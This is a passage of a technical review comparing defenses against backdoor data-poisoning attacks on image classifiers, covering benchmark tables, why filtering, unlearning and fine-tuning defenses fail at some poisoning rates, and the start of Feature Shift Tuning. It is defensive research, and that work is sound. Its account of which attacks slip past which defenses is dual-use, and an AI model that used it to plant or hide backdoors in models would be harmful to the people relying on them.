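| DenseNet-161 | ANP, NC, ABL, FT, NAD, FP, DBD | ANP, NC, ABL, FT, NAD, DBD, FP | 0.90 |

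On DenseNet-161, only one pair of defenses swaps ranks between poisoning rates of 10% and 5%. DBD also climbs to second, but only at 1%, where several of the attacks hardly work even without a defense. The reshuffling between 10% and 5% is therefore not a general property of these seven defenses.

Changing the network can affect defense rankings more than changing the poisoning rate. At a 10% poisoning rate, ANP leaves a mean ASR of 1.4% on PreAct-ResNet18 and 41.9% on MobileNetV3-Large, where it ranks fifth. The two networks' rankings at that rate are almost uncorrelated (τ = −0.05).

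### A second benchmark, on CIFAR-100

Abad and colleagues chose 16 defenses from the 183 papers they surveyed, favoring recent ones with working public code, and ran them with their default settings. They tested poisoning rates of 1% and 5%, the most common in the literature, and added 0.5% and 20% as extreme cases. They also ran the defenses on unpoisoned data. The completed experiments took more than 170 days of computing time.

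The five attacks are BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. AdvDoor's trigger is a single faint pattern that pushes many different pictures toward a wrong label, and Narcissus is a clean-label attack. The networks are ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer.

The next table shows results for eleven of the defenses on CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and networks. Each cell again gives ASR, then clean accuracy, in percent. Without an attack or a defense, the four networks average about 80% clean accuracy.

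| Defense | Acts | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | before training | 8.3 / 12.6 | 22.7 / 12.3 | 47.5 / 12.2 | 68.3 / 9.1 |
| Compatibility clustering | before training | 55.9 / 69.2 | 65.7 / 68.5 | 80.0 / 66.7 | 95.1 / 63.9 |
| Spectral signatures | during training | 41.4 / 53.6 | 63.5 / 57.9 | 79.6 / 55.0 | 95.3 / 46.5 |
| CBD | during training | 30.4 / 48.0 | 46.0 / 59.9 | 13.2 / 46.4 | 37.8 / 40.6 |
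| PDB | during training | 34.3 / 64.6 | 36.7 / 64.8 | 22.0 / 62.2 | 20.7 / 60.5 |
| Trap and Replace | during training | 26.7 / 55.2 | 18.1 / 55.2 | 17.9 / 53.3 | 17.5 / 48.4 |
| NAD | after training | 32.0 / 65.1 | 33.2 / 64.5 | 20.5 / 61.8 | 25.0 / 62.1 |
| I-BAU | after training | 24.6 / 39.4 | 24.6 / 40.2 | 25.9 / 38.6 | 26.2 / 38.2 |
| AIBD | after training | 0.0 / 3.5 | 0.1 / 2.9 | 17.4 / 2.8 | 23.1 / 3.1 |
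| Scale-Up | after training | 48.6 / 62.2 | 62.4 / 63.2 | 78.0 / 61.2 | 84.3 / 55.5 |
| BadExpert | after training | 66.8 / 81.0 | 73.9 / 82.1 | 87.9 / 82.2 | 98.7 / 80.1 |

Meta-Sift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, shows the most dramatic change. Its ASR rises from 8.3% to 68.3%, and it drops from second place to seventh. But its clean accuracy is around 12% at most rates, and just as low on unpoisoned data, so the resulting model is useless at any of these rates. AIBD's near-zero ASR at the low rates is equally useless because its clean accuracy is about 3%.

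CBD is designed to learn features that don't depend on the trigger. It has the lowest ASR of the eleven defenses at a 5% poisoning rate (13.2%), but ranks seventh at 1% (46.0%) and sixth at 20% (37.8%). This fall and rise doesn't look like a simple effect of the rate. Run-to-run variation may contribute, since more than half of the defenses gave widely varying ASRs when Abad and colleagues repeated one condition.

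NAD and PDB are a more practical comparison because both keep clean accuracy above 60%. PDB plants the defender's own backdoor during training to override the attacker's. NAD's ASR is 1.5 to 3.5 points lower than PDB's at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1% and 5%, but 4.3 points higher at 20%. This is technically a rank reversal, but a defender who chose the wrong one would lose little protection.

The rankings of all eleven defenses at 0.5% and 20% poisoning have a τ of 0.45. Compatibility clustering, spectral signatures, Scale-Up and BadExpert fill the bottom four places at every rate, which raises τ, as consistent failures also do in BackdoorBench. Among the other seven defenses, τ is −0.24, so more pairs switch order between the two rates than keep it.

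On ImageNet-1K, Meta-Sift's ASR is 0.1% at the lowest poisoning rate and 1.4% at the highest, and its clean accuracy stays at about 71%. The poisoning rate alone therefore can't explain its collapse on CIFAR-100.

### Are high poisoning rates harder to defend against?

The two benchmarks' results seem to differ on whether defenses weaken as the poisoning rate rises. Averaged over the seven BackdoorBench defenses on PreAct-ResNet18, attack success rate (ASR) rises from 36.7% at a 0.5% poisoning rate to 52.4% at 5%, then falls to 29.6% at 10%. Averaged over the eleven defenses on CIFAR-100, ASR rises throughout, from 33.5% at 0.5% to 53.8% at 20%. Abad and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as the rate increases, whereas Wu and colleagues point out that some defenses do better at higher rates.

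Much of the disagreement comes from the kinds of defense each benchmark tested. Five of the eleven defenses on CIFAR-100 work by filtering. Meta-Sift, compatibility clustering and spectral signatures sort the training data, while Scale-Up and BadExpert flag suspicious inputs once the model is in use. In BackdoorBench, activation clustering and spectral signatures are filters of the training data, and neither is among the seven defenses ranked above. Separating the filters from the rest gives these mean ASRs, in percent:

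| Group | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench, two filters | 38.8 | 54.2 | 91.0 | 94.6 (at 10%) |
| Abad and colleagues, five filters | 44.2 | 57.6 | 74.6 | 88.3 (at 20%) |
| BackdoorBench, five purification defenses | 37.6 | 47.7 | 57.6 | 28.7 (at 10%) |
| Abad and colleagues, other six defenses | 24.7 | 26.5 | 19.5 | 25.1 (at 20%) |

The filters get worse with each increase in the poisoning rate in both benchmarks. Spectral signatures performs similarly in the two despite the different datasets, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 41.6% and 41.4% at a 0.5% poisoning rate, and 62.1% and 63.5% at 1%. The whole upward trend on CIFAR-100 comes from the five filters, while the other six defenses have about the same ASR at the highest poisoning rate as at the lowest. Part of the rise in the filters' ASR reflects stronger attacks, because a defense that removes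 almost nothing has an ASR close to the undefended one.

The averages also cover different attacks. In BackdoorBench, fine-tuning's mean ASR falls by 39 points as the poisoning rate rises from 5% to 10%. The clean-label attacks LC and SIG, which alter the whole target class at 10%, account for more than half of that drop. These attacks can't reach a 10% rate on CIFAR-100, because each class makes up only 1% of the training set.

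Because of the same limit, Narcissus can contribute to the CIFAR-100 averages at 0.5% and 1% but not at 5% or 20%. This may explain most of NAD's apparent improvement from 33.2% at 1% poisoning to 20.5% at 5%. If the five attacks count equally and NAD leaves Narcissus at its undefended average of about 69%, the other four would average about 24% at 1% poisoning, only about four points above the result at 5%.

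## Why defenses that separate poisoned samples fail at some poisoning rates

In both benchmarks, defenses that filter the training data left a higher ASR each time the poisoning rate rose, while ABL dropped to last place when the rate fell to 0.5%. Much of this follows from what each defense does with the images it flags. A defense that deletes poisoned images has to catch nearly all of them, which gets harder as their number grows. A defense that unlearns the trigger, as ABL does, needs only a few hundred poisoned images, but it damages the model if most of the images it flags are clean. At low poisoning rates, the training set may not contain a few hundred poisoned images.

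### Four ways to sort a poisoned dataset

Activation clustering (AC) first trains a model normally on the poisoned dataset. It then records each training picture's features, the numbers the network computes just before its output layer. Among the pictures labeled "airplane", the trucks with a white square should have unusual features, because the model classifies them by the square rather than by wings. AC compresses each class's features to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters. It treats the smaller cluster in the target class as poisoned, deletes it, and retrains the model from scratch.

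Spectral signatures uses the same features but scores each picture instead of clustering them. It finds the direction along which the features of a class vary most, and a picture's score is its squared distance from the class average along that direction. It then deletes the highest-scoring pictures and retrains the model.

ABL uses the loss (the model's error on a picture) to look for poisoned pictures during training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) proposed it after experiments that poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned pictures than on clean ones, and for six attacks the loss on poisoned pictures was almost zero after two epochs. ABL therefore sets aside the pictures with the lowest loss early in training and later makes the model unlearn them.

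DBD looks for a high loss instead. It first trains most of the network without labels, so a truck with a white square should get features similar to those of other trucks. DBD then adds a classifier and trains it with the labels. The label "airplane" doesn't fit that truck's features, so its loss is high. DBD removes the labels from high-loss pictures and uses the pictures as unlabeled data in a final round of training.

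Wu and colleagues used these settings for all attacks and poisoning rates:

| Defense | Sign of poisoning | Cut-off | Treatment of flagged pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | Separate cluster within a class | The smaller of two clusters | Delete and retrain |
| Spectral signatures | Far from the class average | 85th percentile | Delete and retrain |
| ABL | Low loss after 20 epochs | Lowest 1% of the dataset | Unlearn |
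| DBD | High loss after label-free training | Highest 50% of the dataset | Drop the label, keep the picture |

These cut-offs don't change with the poisoning rate. ABL and DBD always flag the same number of pictures, and spectral signatures flags the same share of a class. Only AC can flag a larger share when more of the class is poisoned.

### Why a few poisoned pictures are hard to see

Suppose that a share e of the pictures labeled "airplane" is poisoned, and that their average features differ from those of real airplanes by a shift d. The class average then lies a fraction e of the way from the real airplanes to the poisoned pictures. Along the direction of d, the poisoned pictures are (1 − e)|d| from the class average, and the real airplanes are e|d| from it on the other side. The variance that the poisoning adds in this direction is the average of the squared distances:

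e · (1 − e)²|d|² + (1 − e) · e²|d|² = e(1 − e)|d|².

For a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, e is about 1% at a 0.1% poisoning rate and 50% at a 10% rate. The second figure rises to 53% if the attacker draws pictures from all ten classes, because some of them already belong to the target class. The added variance is about 25 times larger at the high rate (0.25|d|²) than at the low rate (0.01|d|²).

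The real airplanes also vary, since some are in the sky and some are on a runway. Let σ² be the variance of their features in the direction where they vary most. Spectral signatures can pick out the direction of d only if the variance added by poisoning is large enough compared with σ².

AC has the same difficulty. K-means, the usual clustering method, prefers the split that puts the most variance between the two clusters. Separating poisoned pictures from real airplanes puts e(1 − e)|d|² between them. Cutting the real airplanes in half puts about 0.64σ² between the halves, if their features follow a bell curve. The poisoned pictures therefore get their own cluster only if the shift is larger than roughly 0.8σ / √(e(1 − e)):

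| Poisoning rate | e, dirty-label | e(1 − e) | Shift needed, in multiples of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.010 | 8.1 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 0.045 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.083 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 33% | 0.222 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.250 | 1.6 |

These thresholds are rough because real features don't follow bell curves exactly. They are also based on a constant shift, but a model that has barely learned the trigger will shift the poisoned pictures' features very little. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) plots the features for the Blended attack at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.1%, and the poisoned pictures are less distinct at the lower rate.

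### Why many poisoned pictures are hard to remove

A higher poisoning rate makes the direction of d easier to find, but it also moves the class average toward the poisoned pictures, so they no longer look like outliers. The average gap between the spectral score of a poisoned picture and that of a real airplane, along the direction of d, is

(1 − e)²|d|² − e²|d|² = (1 − 2e)|d|².

At e = 50%, this gap is zero. Above 50%, real airplanes get the higher scores and the defense deletes them first.

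The quota is a separate problem. If a cut-off at the 85th percentile deletes the highest-scoring 15% of the target class, it can't remove all the poisoned pictures at the two highest rates, even with perfect scores:

| Poisoning rate | Score gap, in multiples of d² | Pictures labeled "airplane" | Pictures deleted | Poisoned pictures left, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 5,050 | 758 | 0 |
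| 0.5% | 0.90 | 5,250 | 788 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 5,500 | 825 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 7,500 | 1,125 | 1,375 |
| 10% | 0.00 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |

AC has no fixed quota, but it assumes that poisoned pictures are the minority of their class. That assumption fails at a 10% rate. If the attacker draws from all ten classes, the target class has 5,000 poisoned pictures and 4,500 clean ones, so even if AC separates them perfectly, it deletes the clean airplanes and keeps every poisoned picture. A clean-label attack at 10% poisons all 5,000 airplanes, leaving no clean ones to separate. AC still splits the class in two and keeps the larger cluster, which has at least 2,500 poisoned pictures.

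Results for individual attacks in Wu and colleagues' tables for PreAct-ResNet18 show where these filters stop working. All values are ASRs in percent:

| Poisoning rate | BadNets, no defense | After AC | After spectral signatures | LC, no defense | After AC | After spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50.06 | 2.29 | 7.91 | 18.61 | 7.31 | 13.64 |
| 1% | 74.73 | 27.18 | 74.20 | 90.63 | 12.12 | 37.36 |
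| 5% | 88.74 | 75.61 | 69.40 | 99.50 | 97.29 | 99.50 |
| 10% | 95.03 | 86.23 | 92.41 | 99.92 | 98.97 | 99.50 |

The label-consistent attack (LC) fits the rule that activation clustering (AC) works when poisoned images are a small minority of the target class. At a 1% poisoning rate, LC's poisoned images make up 10% of that class, and AC nearly removes a strong backdoor. At 5%, they make up half the class, and AC has almost no effect.

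The rule can't explain the BadNets result at 5% poisoning, where poisoned pictures are only a third of the class but the ASR after AC is still 75.61%. Without a defense, BadNets reaches about the same ASR (74.73%) with 500 poisoned pictures, so AC could have deleted four-fifths of the 2,500 poisoned pictures and still left the ASR this high.

Whether a filter stops an attack depends on how many poisoned pictures it misses. BadNets hardly works with 50 poisoned pictures, and to leave only that many, a filter must catch 80% of them at a 0.5% poisoning rate, 90% at 1%, 98% at 5% and 99% at 10%. A filter that always catches 90% would defeat BadNets at 1% but leave 500 poisoned pictures at 10%. This is why AC and spectral signatures can do well against BadNets at 0.5%, even though the poisoned pictures are harder to detect at that rate.

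### ABL flags 500 pictures at every rate

Li and colleagues decided against deleting low-loss pictures because some poisoned pictures have a high loss early in training, many clean ones have a low loss later, and a few of the attacks they tested succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned pictures. Unlearning avoids this problem because a sample of the poisoned pictures is enough to teach the model that the trigger does not mean "airplane".

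In BackdoorBench, ABL has three stages on CIFAR-10:

1. For 20 epochs, it trains on all pictures but reverses the training step for any picture whose loss is below 0.5, which pushes the loss back up. At a loss of 0.5, the model gives the picture's label a probability of about 61%. This holds clean pictures near the threshold, while poisoned ones should fall through it because the model learns them so quickly. ABL then isolates the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which is 500 pictures.
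2. For 60 epochs, it trains normally on the remaining pictures to recover accuracy.
3. For 20 epochs, it unlearns the isolated pictures by raising the loss on them.

The objective that Li and colleagues give for unlearning is

L = (average loss on the remaining pictures) − (average loss on the isolated pictures).

Minimizing L weakens the model's link between the trigger and the target class if the isolated pictures are poisoned, but it makes the model worse at recognizing ordinary objects if they are clean.

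Li and colleagues state that the isolation rate should be much smaller than the poisoning rate, for example 1% against 10%, and report that isolating 1% also works at a poisoning rate of 50%. At 0.1%, this assumption is impossible to meet. The dataset has only 50 poisoned pictures, so at least 450 of the isolated 500 are clean. The BadNets results in Wu and colleagues' tables deteriorate as the poisoning rate approaches the isolation rate:

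| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pictures | Clean pictures among the 500, at least | ASR, no defense | ASR after ABL | C-Acc after ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 450 | 1.23 | 1.99 | 81.44 |
| 0.5% | 250 | 250 | 50.06 | 71.78 | 68.40 |
| 1% | 500 | 0 | 74.73 | 53.20 | 72.81 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 0 | 88.74 | 0.00 | 84.08 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 0 | 95.03 | 0.00 | 83.32 |

At a 0.5% poisoning rate, ABL raises the ASR of six of the eight attacks, including BadNets, which rises by 22 points. The largest increase is for WaNet, from 1.12% to 75.28%, but the model's clean accuracy is then only 42.48%. A model this inaccurate may classify many images as "airplane" with or without a trigger, so the increase isn't good evidence of a stronger backdoor.

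A high enough poisoning rate does not guarantee that ABL isolates poisoned pictures. When Wu and colleagues tested it against the LC attack at a 10% poisoning rate, all 500 isolated pictures were poisoned, and the ASR after ABL was 0.00%. At 5%, none of the isolated pictures were poisoned, and the ASR was still 99.37%.

At the 5% rate, there were 2,500 poisoned pictures to find, five times as many as ABL needed. Picking 500 pictures at random would have caught about 25, but ABL caught none. The lowest-loss pictures were therefore systematically clean, so selecting for low loss favored clean pictures over poisoned ones. Wu and colleagues found that the gap in loss between poisoned and clean pictures was larger at the high rate.

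LC's distortions may be one reason, since they could make its poisoned airplane images slower to learn than the easiest clean images. At a 10% poisoning rate, however, the trigger alone is enough to identify the class, so the loss on those airplane images can fall quickly.

ABL also isolates different images from run to run. When Wu and colleagues repeated the evaluations with five random seeds, the ASR after ABL fluctuated widely for some attacks at low poisoning rates, and they traced this to its unstable isolation step.

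A low poisoning rate is less of a problem for ABL when the trigger is easy to learn. Qi and colleagues tested ABL at low rates against a version of BadNets that succeeded 100% of the time, and it cut the ASR to 7.7%. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the loss falls faster for stronger attacks. But ABL barely affected SSBA, an equally strong attack in Qi and colleagues' tests, lowering its ASR only from 100% to 99.6%. They attribute failures like this to triggers that differ from image to image. Overall, ABL brought the ASR below 20% for four of eleven attacks.

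### DBD depends on labels that look wrong

DBD's cut-off leaves plenty of room. It drops the labels of 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, five times the number of poisoned pictures at a 10% rate. Flagging a clean picture also costs less than it does in ABL, because DBD can still learn from the picture. Neither a quota that is too small nor a shortage of poisoned pictures can explain its failures, which occur mostly at high rates. These are the ASRs that DBD leaves on PreAct-ResNet18, in percent:

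| Attack | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 0.00 | 0.01 | 8.04 | 99.99 | 99.98 |
| SSBA | 4.42 | 7.00 | 1.13 | 11.34 | 99.51 |
| SIG | 0.07 | 72.37 | 67.82 | 95.58 | 100.00 |
| LC | 3.27 | 3.73 | 6.47 | 5.83 | 0.00 |

DBD probably fails against Blended at higher poisoning rates because label-free training can also learn the trigger. The network groups pictures that look alike. If thousands of them contain a faint Hello Kitty, the network can learn it as a feature and group the poisoned pictures together, even though they show different objects. The classifier then easily learns to label this group "airplane", so its loss on these pictures is low and DBD keeps their labels. With 500 poisoned pictures or fewer, the network is less likely to learn the pattern. SSBA's trigger is much fainter, which would explain why it takes 5,000 poisoned pictures for DBD to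 fail. The benchmark did not test this explanation directly.

SIG defeats DBD at much lower rates. DBD separates out pictures whose features don't match their labels, and SIG is a clean-label attack, so its poisoned pictures are correctly labeled as airplanes. LC is also a clean-label attack, but DBD stops it at every rate, possibly because LC's distortions give its pictures features that no longer match the label "airplane".

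### Confusion training

AC and spectral signatures rely on poisoned pictures standing out in an ordinary model. Qi and colleagues argue that a defender, who controls the training, should instead train a model solely to make them stand out. Their method, confusion training, deliberately destroys the model's ability to recognize ordinary objects but preserves its response to the trigger.

The defender needs a small set of clean pictures, 2,000 in the main experiments. Starting from a model trained normally on the poisoned dataset, each training step combines a batch from that dataset with a batch of the clean pictures under random wrong labels:

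loss = [loss on the poisoned dataset's batch + (λ − 1) · loss on the mislabeled clean batch] / λ.

The weight λ is greater than 2, so the mislabeled pictures dominate training, and the model stops associating wings with "airplane". These pictures get new wrong labels at every step, which keeps the model from memorizing them. None of them contains the trigger, so the model still associates the white square with "airplane". By the end of training, the model misclassifies most clean training pictures but still gives the poisoned ones the attacker's label. The defender therefore flags every picture whose label in the training set matches the model's prediction.

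Repeating the procedure helps at low poisoning rates. After each round, the defender removes the pictures with the highest loss, most of which should be clean, and runs the next round on the rest. If 50 of 50,000 pictures are poisoned and each round removes half of the remaining pictures, all of them clean, the poisoning rate rises from 0.1% to 3.2% in five rounds. Finally, the defender identifies the likely target classes and flags only pictures in those classes.

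Qi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 against eleven attacks, using for each the lowest poisoning rate they could find that still gave a high ASR. They compared it with AC, spectral signatures, and two later detectors, SCAn and SPECTRE, which analyze the same kind of features with more refined statistics. The table shows the percentage of poisoned pictures each detector caught, averaged over three runs. The last row shows the range of false-positive rates (the share of clean pictures wrongly flagged).

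| Attack | Spectral signatures | AC | SCAn | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blended | 91.8 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Trojan | 18.0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LC | 58.7 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SIG | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Input-aware | 68.0 | 0 | 96.0 | 100 | 99.8 |
| SSBA | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 100 |
| WaNet | 87.2 | 94.8 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 96.5 |
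| TaCT | 25.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Adap-Patch | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 77.8 | 96.0 |
| Adap-Blend | 51.6 | 0 | 0 | 90.2 | 96.2 |
| False positives | 4.2–48.0 | 2.5–5.6 | 0–2.0 | 2.0–22.7 | 0.3–3.5 |

AC usually catches either nearly all the poisoned images or none. The variance calculation predicts this for a method that makes one split per class, because the split either separates the poisoned images from the clean ones or leaves them in a cluster with airplane images. AC catches none in six of the eleven attacks. Only three of those six (TaCT, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend) were designed to keep poisoned features close to clean ones.

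SPECTRE comes closest to confusion training on CIFAR-10 but does not transfer well to GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. On GTSRB, it catches none of the poisoned images in four of nine attacks, while confusion training catches at least 94% in all nine. Models retrained on the data cleaned by confusion training had an attack success rate (ASR) below 5% for every attack on both datasets.

Qi and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 10%. At both of those rates, confusion training detected close to 100% of the poisoned pictures in most cases. Its detection rate was lower against Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend at 0.1%, but it still beat SCAn and SPECTRE in those cases.

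The network architecture and the size of the clean set limit the method more than the poisoning rate does. The method was stable with ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which Qi and colleagues attribute to those networks being harder to train. With only 250 clean images, it wrongly flagged up to 21.4% of the clean training data, and its detection rate against Adap-Patch fell to 84.3%. The retrained models were still more than 91% accurate.

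At very low poisoning rates, even an accurate detector can flag more clean pictures than poisoned ones. Suppose 50 pictures in a training set of 50,000 are poisoned, a rate of 0.1%, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of the clean pictures. It flags about 550 pictures, of which about 500 are clean. Deleting them removes about 1% of the training data, which hardly matters. Passing them to ABL's unlearning step would recreate the problem ABL has at 0.1%, because about nine in ten would be clean.

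### Starting from clean pictures

Several other methods use a small clean set as a reference. Like ABL, ASSET uses the training loss, but it trains a model to lower the loss on a clean set while raising it on the suspect dataset. The two effects roughly cancel for clean pictures and leave the poisoned ones with a high loss. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* describes ABL and DBD as two ways of splitting a dataset into trusted and untrusted parts. Its own method starts the split with ten clean pictures per class, or 100 in total on CIFAR-10.

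Meta-Sift is for defenders who have no clean pictures. It searches the poisoned dataset for a small clean subset, which Qi and colleagues mention as a possible starting point for other defenses. The search gets easier as the poisoning rate falls. At 0.1%, 250 pictures drawn at random have a 78% chance of containing no poison. At 10%, they would contain about 25 poisoned pictures. Confusion training would give those 25 random labels, which would teach the model to ignore the trigger, the only pattern the defense needs it to retain.

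This fits Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, where Meta-Sift's ASR rises steeply with the poisoning rate. Its clean accuracy there is also very low, possibly because a subset large enough to start another defense can be far too small to train a 100-class classifier.

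## Why fine-tuning, pruning and unlearning respond differently to the poisoning rate

The poisoning rate affects purification defenses even though they usually work without the poisoned pictures, because a backdoor learned from 5,000 pictures changes the network's weights differently from one learned from 250. Plain fine-tuning removes a backdoor only as a side effect of other changes to the weights, so its success varies widely with the poisoning rate and with how aggressively the defender tunes. ANP and I-BAU search for the backdoor itself and give more consistent results, though some strong attacks still survive them at low poisoning rates.

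### Fine-tuning on pictures without the trigger

The pictures used for fine-tuning (FT) don't contain the trigger, a white square, so the training objective doesn't penalize the model for linking it to the label "airplane". That link weakens only if the updates happen to change the weights it depends on.

If the model already fits the tuning pictures well, those updates are very small and change it little. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, each picture pushes up the score of its correct class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that class. A picture with p = 0.999 contributes 0.001, while a misclassified picture with p = 0.01 contributes 0.99, about a thousand times as much.

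Fine-pruning (FP) deletes neurons that are inactive on clean images, on the assumption that these same neurons are activated by images containing the trigger. In BackdoorBench, this pruning may lower the model's clean accuracy by up to 10%, and the fine-tuning that follows is meant to recover it.

Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes the original backdoored model twice, starting from the same weights each time. The first run, which lasts ten epochs in BackdoorBench, produces a teacher model. The second run also trains the model's attention maps, which summarize where in the image a layer responds, to resemble the teacher's. If the first run left the backdoor in the teacher, imitating the teacher will not remove it.

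These are the ASRs that Wu and colleagues measured after plain fine-tuning on PreAct-ResNet18, in percent:

| Attack | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.94 | 10.36 | 4.49 | 1.48 |
| Blended | 90.68 | 91.96 | 98.78 | 96.11 |
| LC | 10.82 | 87.16 | 96.34 | 11.34 |
| SIG | 81.77 | 88.17 | 96.42 | 2.37 |
| LF | 69.64 | 82.54 | 93.62 | 78.44 |
| SSBA | 27.97 | 61.32 | 87.46 | 74.79 |
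| Input-aware | 75.64 | 77.68 | 89.34 | 1.72 |
| WaNet | 0.76 | 0.68 | 31.32 | 17.10 |

The rise in ASR after fine-tuning, up to a 5% poisoning rate, mostly reflects stronger attacks. For attacks other than BadNets and WaNet, fine-tuning lowers the ASR by at most 12 points at these three rates, so the ASR after fine-tuning rises with the undefended ASR. In two cases fine-tuning increases the ASR, from 83.40% to 88.17% for SIG at a 1% rate and from 56.06% to 75.64% for Input-aware at 0.5%.

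LC, SIG and Input-aware account for 85% of the sharp drop in the mean between poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. With FP and NAD, ASR also collapses on these three attacks. For example, FP leaves an ASR of 96.71% against LC at 5% and 0.44% at 10%.

That last figure overstates FP's success, because the trigger still makes the model misclassify most of LC's triggered pictures, though no longer as "airplane". After FP, the model assigns only 13.32% of these pictures to their true class, against 59.58% after plain fine-tuning.

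### How well the poisoned model fits the tuning pictures

Wu and colleagues explain the rise and fall by how well the poisoned model already fits the clean pictures used for tuning, with the LC attack as their example. Before any defense, the model poisoned at 5% classified 99% of the 2,500 tuning pictures correctly, and the model poisoned at 10% classified 92% correctly, or about 25 errors against 200. Fine-tuning therefore had more errors to correct at 10%, and it changed the neurons' average activations much more than at 5%.

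The explanation fits LC well, but that probably depends on a peculiarity of clean-label attacks at a 10% poisoning rate. At that rate, LC alters every airplane in the training set, and Turner and colleagues had found that a model trained this way fails to recognize airplanes without the trigger. A random tuning set of 2,500 contains about 250 clean airplanes, enough to account for all 200 errors. To fix them, fine-tuning has to teach the model to recognize clean airplanes, which means changing the output that the trigger controls. Clean accuracy also rises, from 84.59% to 90.83%. SIG, the other clean-label attack, behaves almost identically.

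Most dirty-label attacks barely affect the model's fit. For Blended, undefended clean accuracy is 93.67% at a 5% poisoning rate and 93.47% at 10%, and fine-tuning fails about equally at both rates. For BadNets, LF and SSBA, the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning is 3 to 15 points lower at 10% than at 5%.

Input-aware is the exception. It is a dirty-label attack, and the undefended model's clean accuracy drops by less than a point between 5% and 10% poisoning, yet the ASR after fine-tuning drops by 88 points. Wu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning runs with five random seeds and got nearly the same curves, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop. A poor fit to the fine-tuning images doesn't explain it either.

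Fine-tuning looks strong at a 10% poisoning rate in large part because of two attacks that an attacker would be foolish to run at that rate, since the resulting model can't recognize its target class.

### Where fine-tuning fails at low rates

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found a more regular pattern in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC at rates from 0.5% to 20% (up to 10% for LC) and trained a ResNet-18 on each version. They compared plain fine-tuning with linear probing (LP), which retrains only the network's last layer.

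Both methods worked against BadNets, Blended and SSBA at poisoning rates of 10% and above but failed at 5% and below. At the higher rates, linear probing brought the ASR below 5% for every attack and lost at most 2.5 points of clean accuracy. Against LC, both methods still worked at 5% but failed below it. The only low ASR at a low poisoning rate was for SSBA at 0.5%, where the undefended attack succeeded only half the time. Min and colleagues saw the same pattern on ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset.

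They base their explanation on the network's features. They write the network as a feature extractor φ followed by a linear classifier with weights w, so the class scores for a picture x are wᵀφ(x). They plotted the features for the Blended attack in two dimensions. At a 10% poisoning rate, the triggered pictures formed a separate group from the clean pictures of the target class. At 1%, the two groups were mixed together.

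If the features of real airplanes and triggered pictures form separate groups, a new linear classifier can label the airplanes correctly and still assign the triggered pictures to other classes. If a truck with the trigger has the same features as a real airplane, no linear classifier can separate them, so linear probing can't succeed and the extractor has to change. Plain fine-tuning does update the extractor, but in the plot for the 1% poisoning rate, the groups still overlapped afterward.

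A two-dimensional plot of one attack is thin evidence, because the projection can distort distances. Min and colleagues therefore also tested the idea by forcing the features to move. In FE-tuning, they replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it, and tuned only the extractor. In FT-init, they also started from a random last layer but tuned the whole network. The table shows the ASR in percent, with mean clean accuracy in the last row:

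| Attack and rate | No defense | LP | FT | FT-init | FE-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 1% | 100 | 100 | 99.83 | 16.72 | 3.18 |
| BadNets, 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 99.07 | 79.32 | 7.41 |
| Blended, 1% | 98.12 | 98.98 | 82.36 | 61.23 | 8.50 |
| Blended, 0.5% | 92.46 | 93.72 | 75.99 | 49.80 | 6.48 |
| SSBA, 1% | 79.54 | 82.39 | 30.16 | 21.04 | 5.58 |
| SSBA, 0.5% | 50.20 | 51.67 | 12.69 | 6.69 | 2.50 |
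| LC, 1% | 99.16 | 99.98 | 94.83 | 89.86 | 64.97 |
| LC, 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 99.96 | 96.16 | 22.22 |
| Mean clean accuracy | 94.68 | 94.35 | 92.61 | 93.64 | 91.81 |

Linear probing has no effect on the backdoor at these rates, while FE-tuning, which changes the features most, works best by a wide margin. These results support the explanation better than the plots do. But FE-tuning lowers clean accuracy by nearly three points, because the extractor has to adapt to a random last layer that stays fixed.

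### Feature Shift Tuning

Feature Shift Tuning (FST) keeps the pressure on the features but lets the last layer learn. It starts from a random last layer and tunes the whole network to minimize

(average loss on the clean pictures) + α · ⟨w, w₀⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖,

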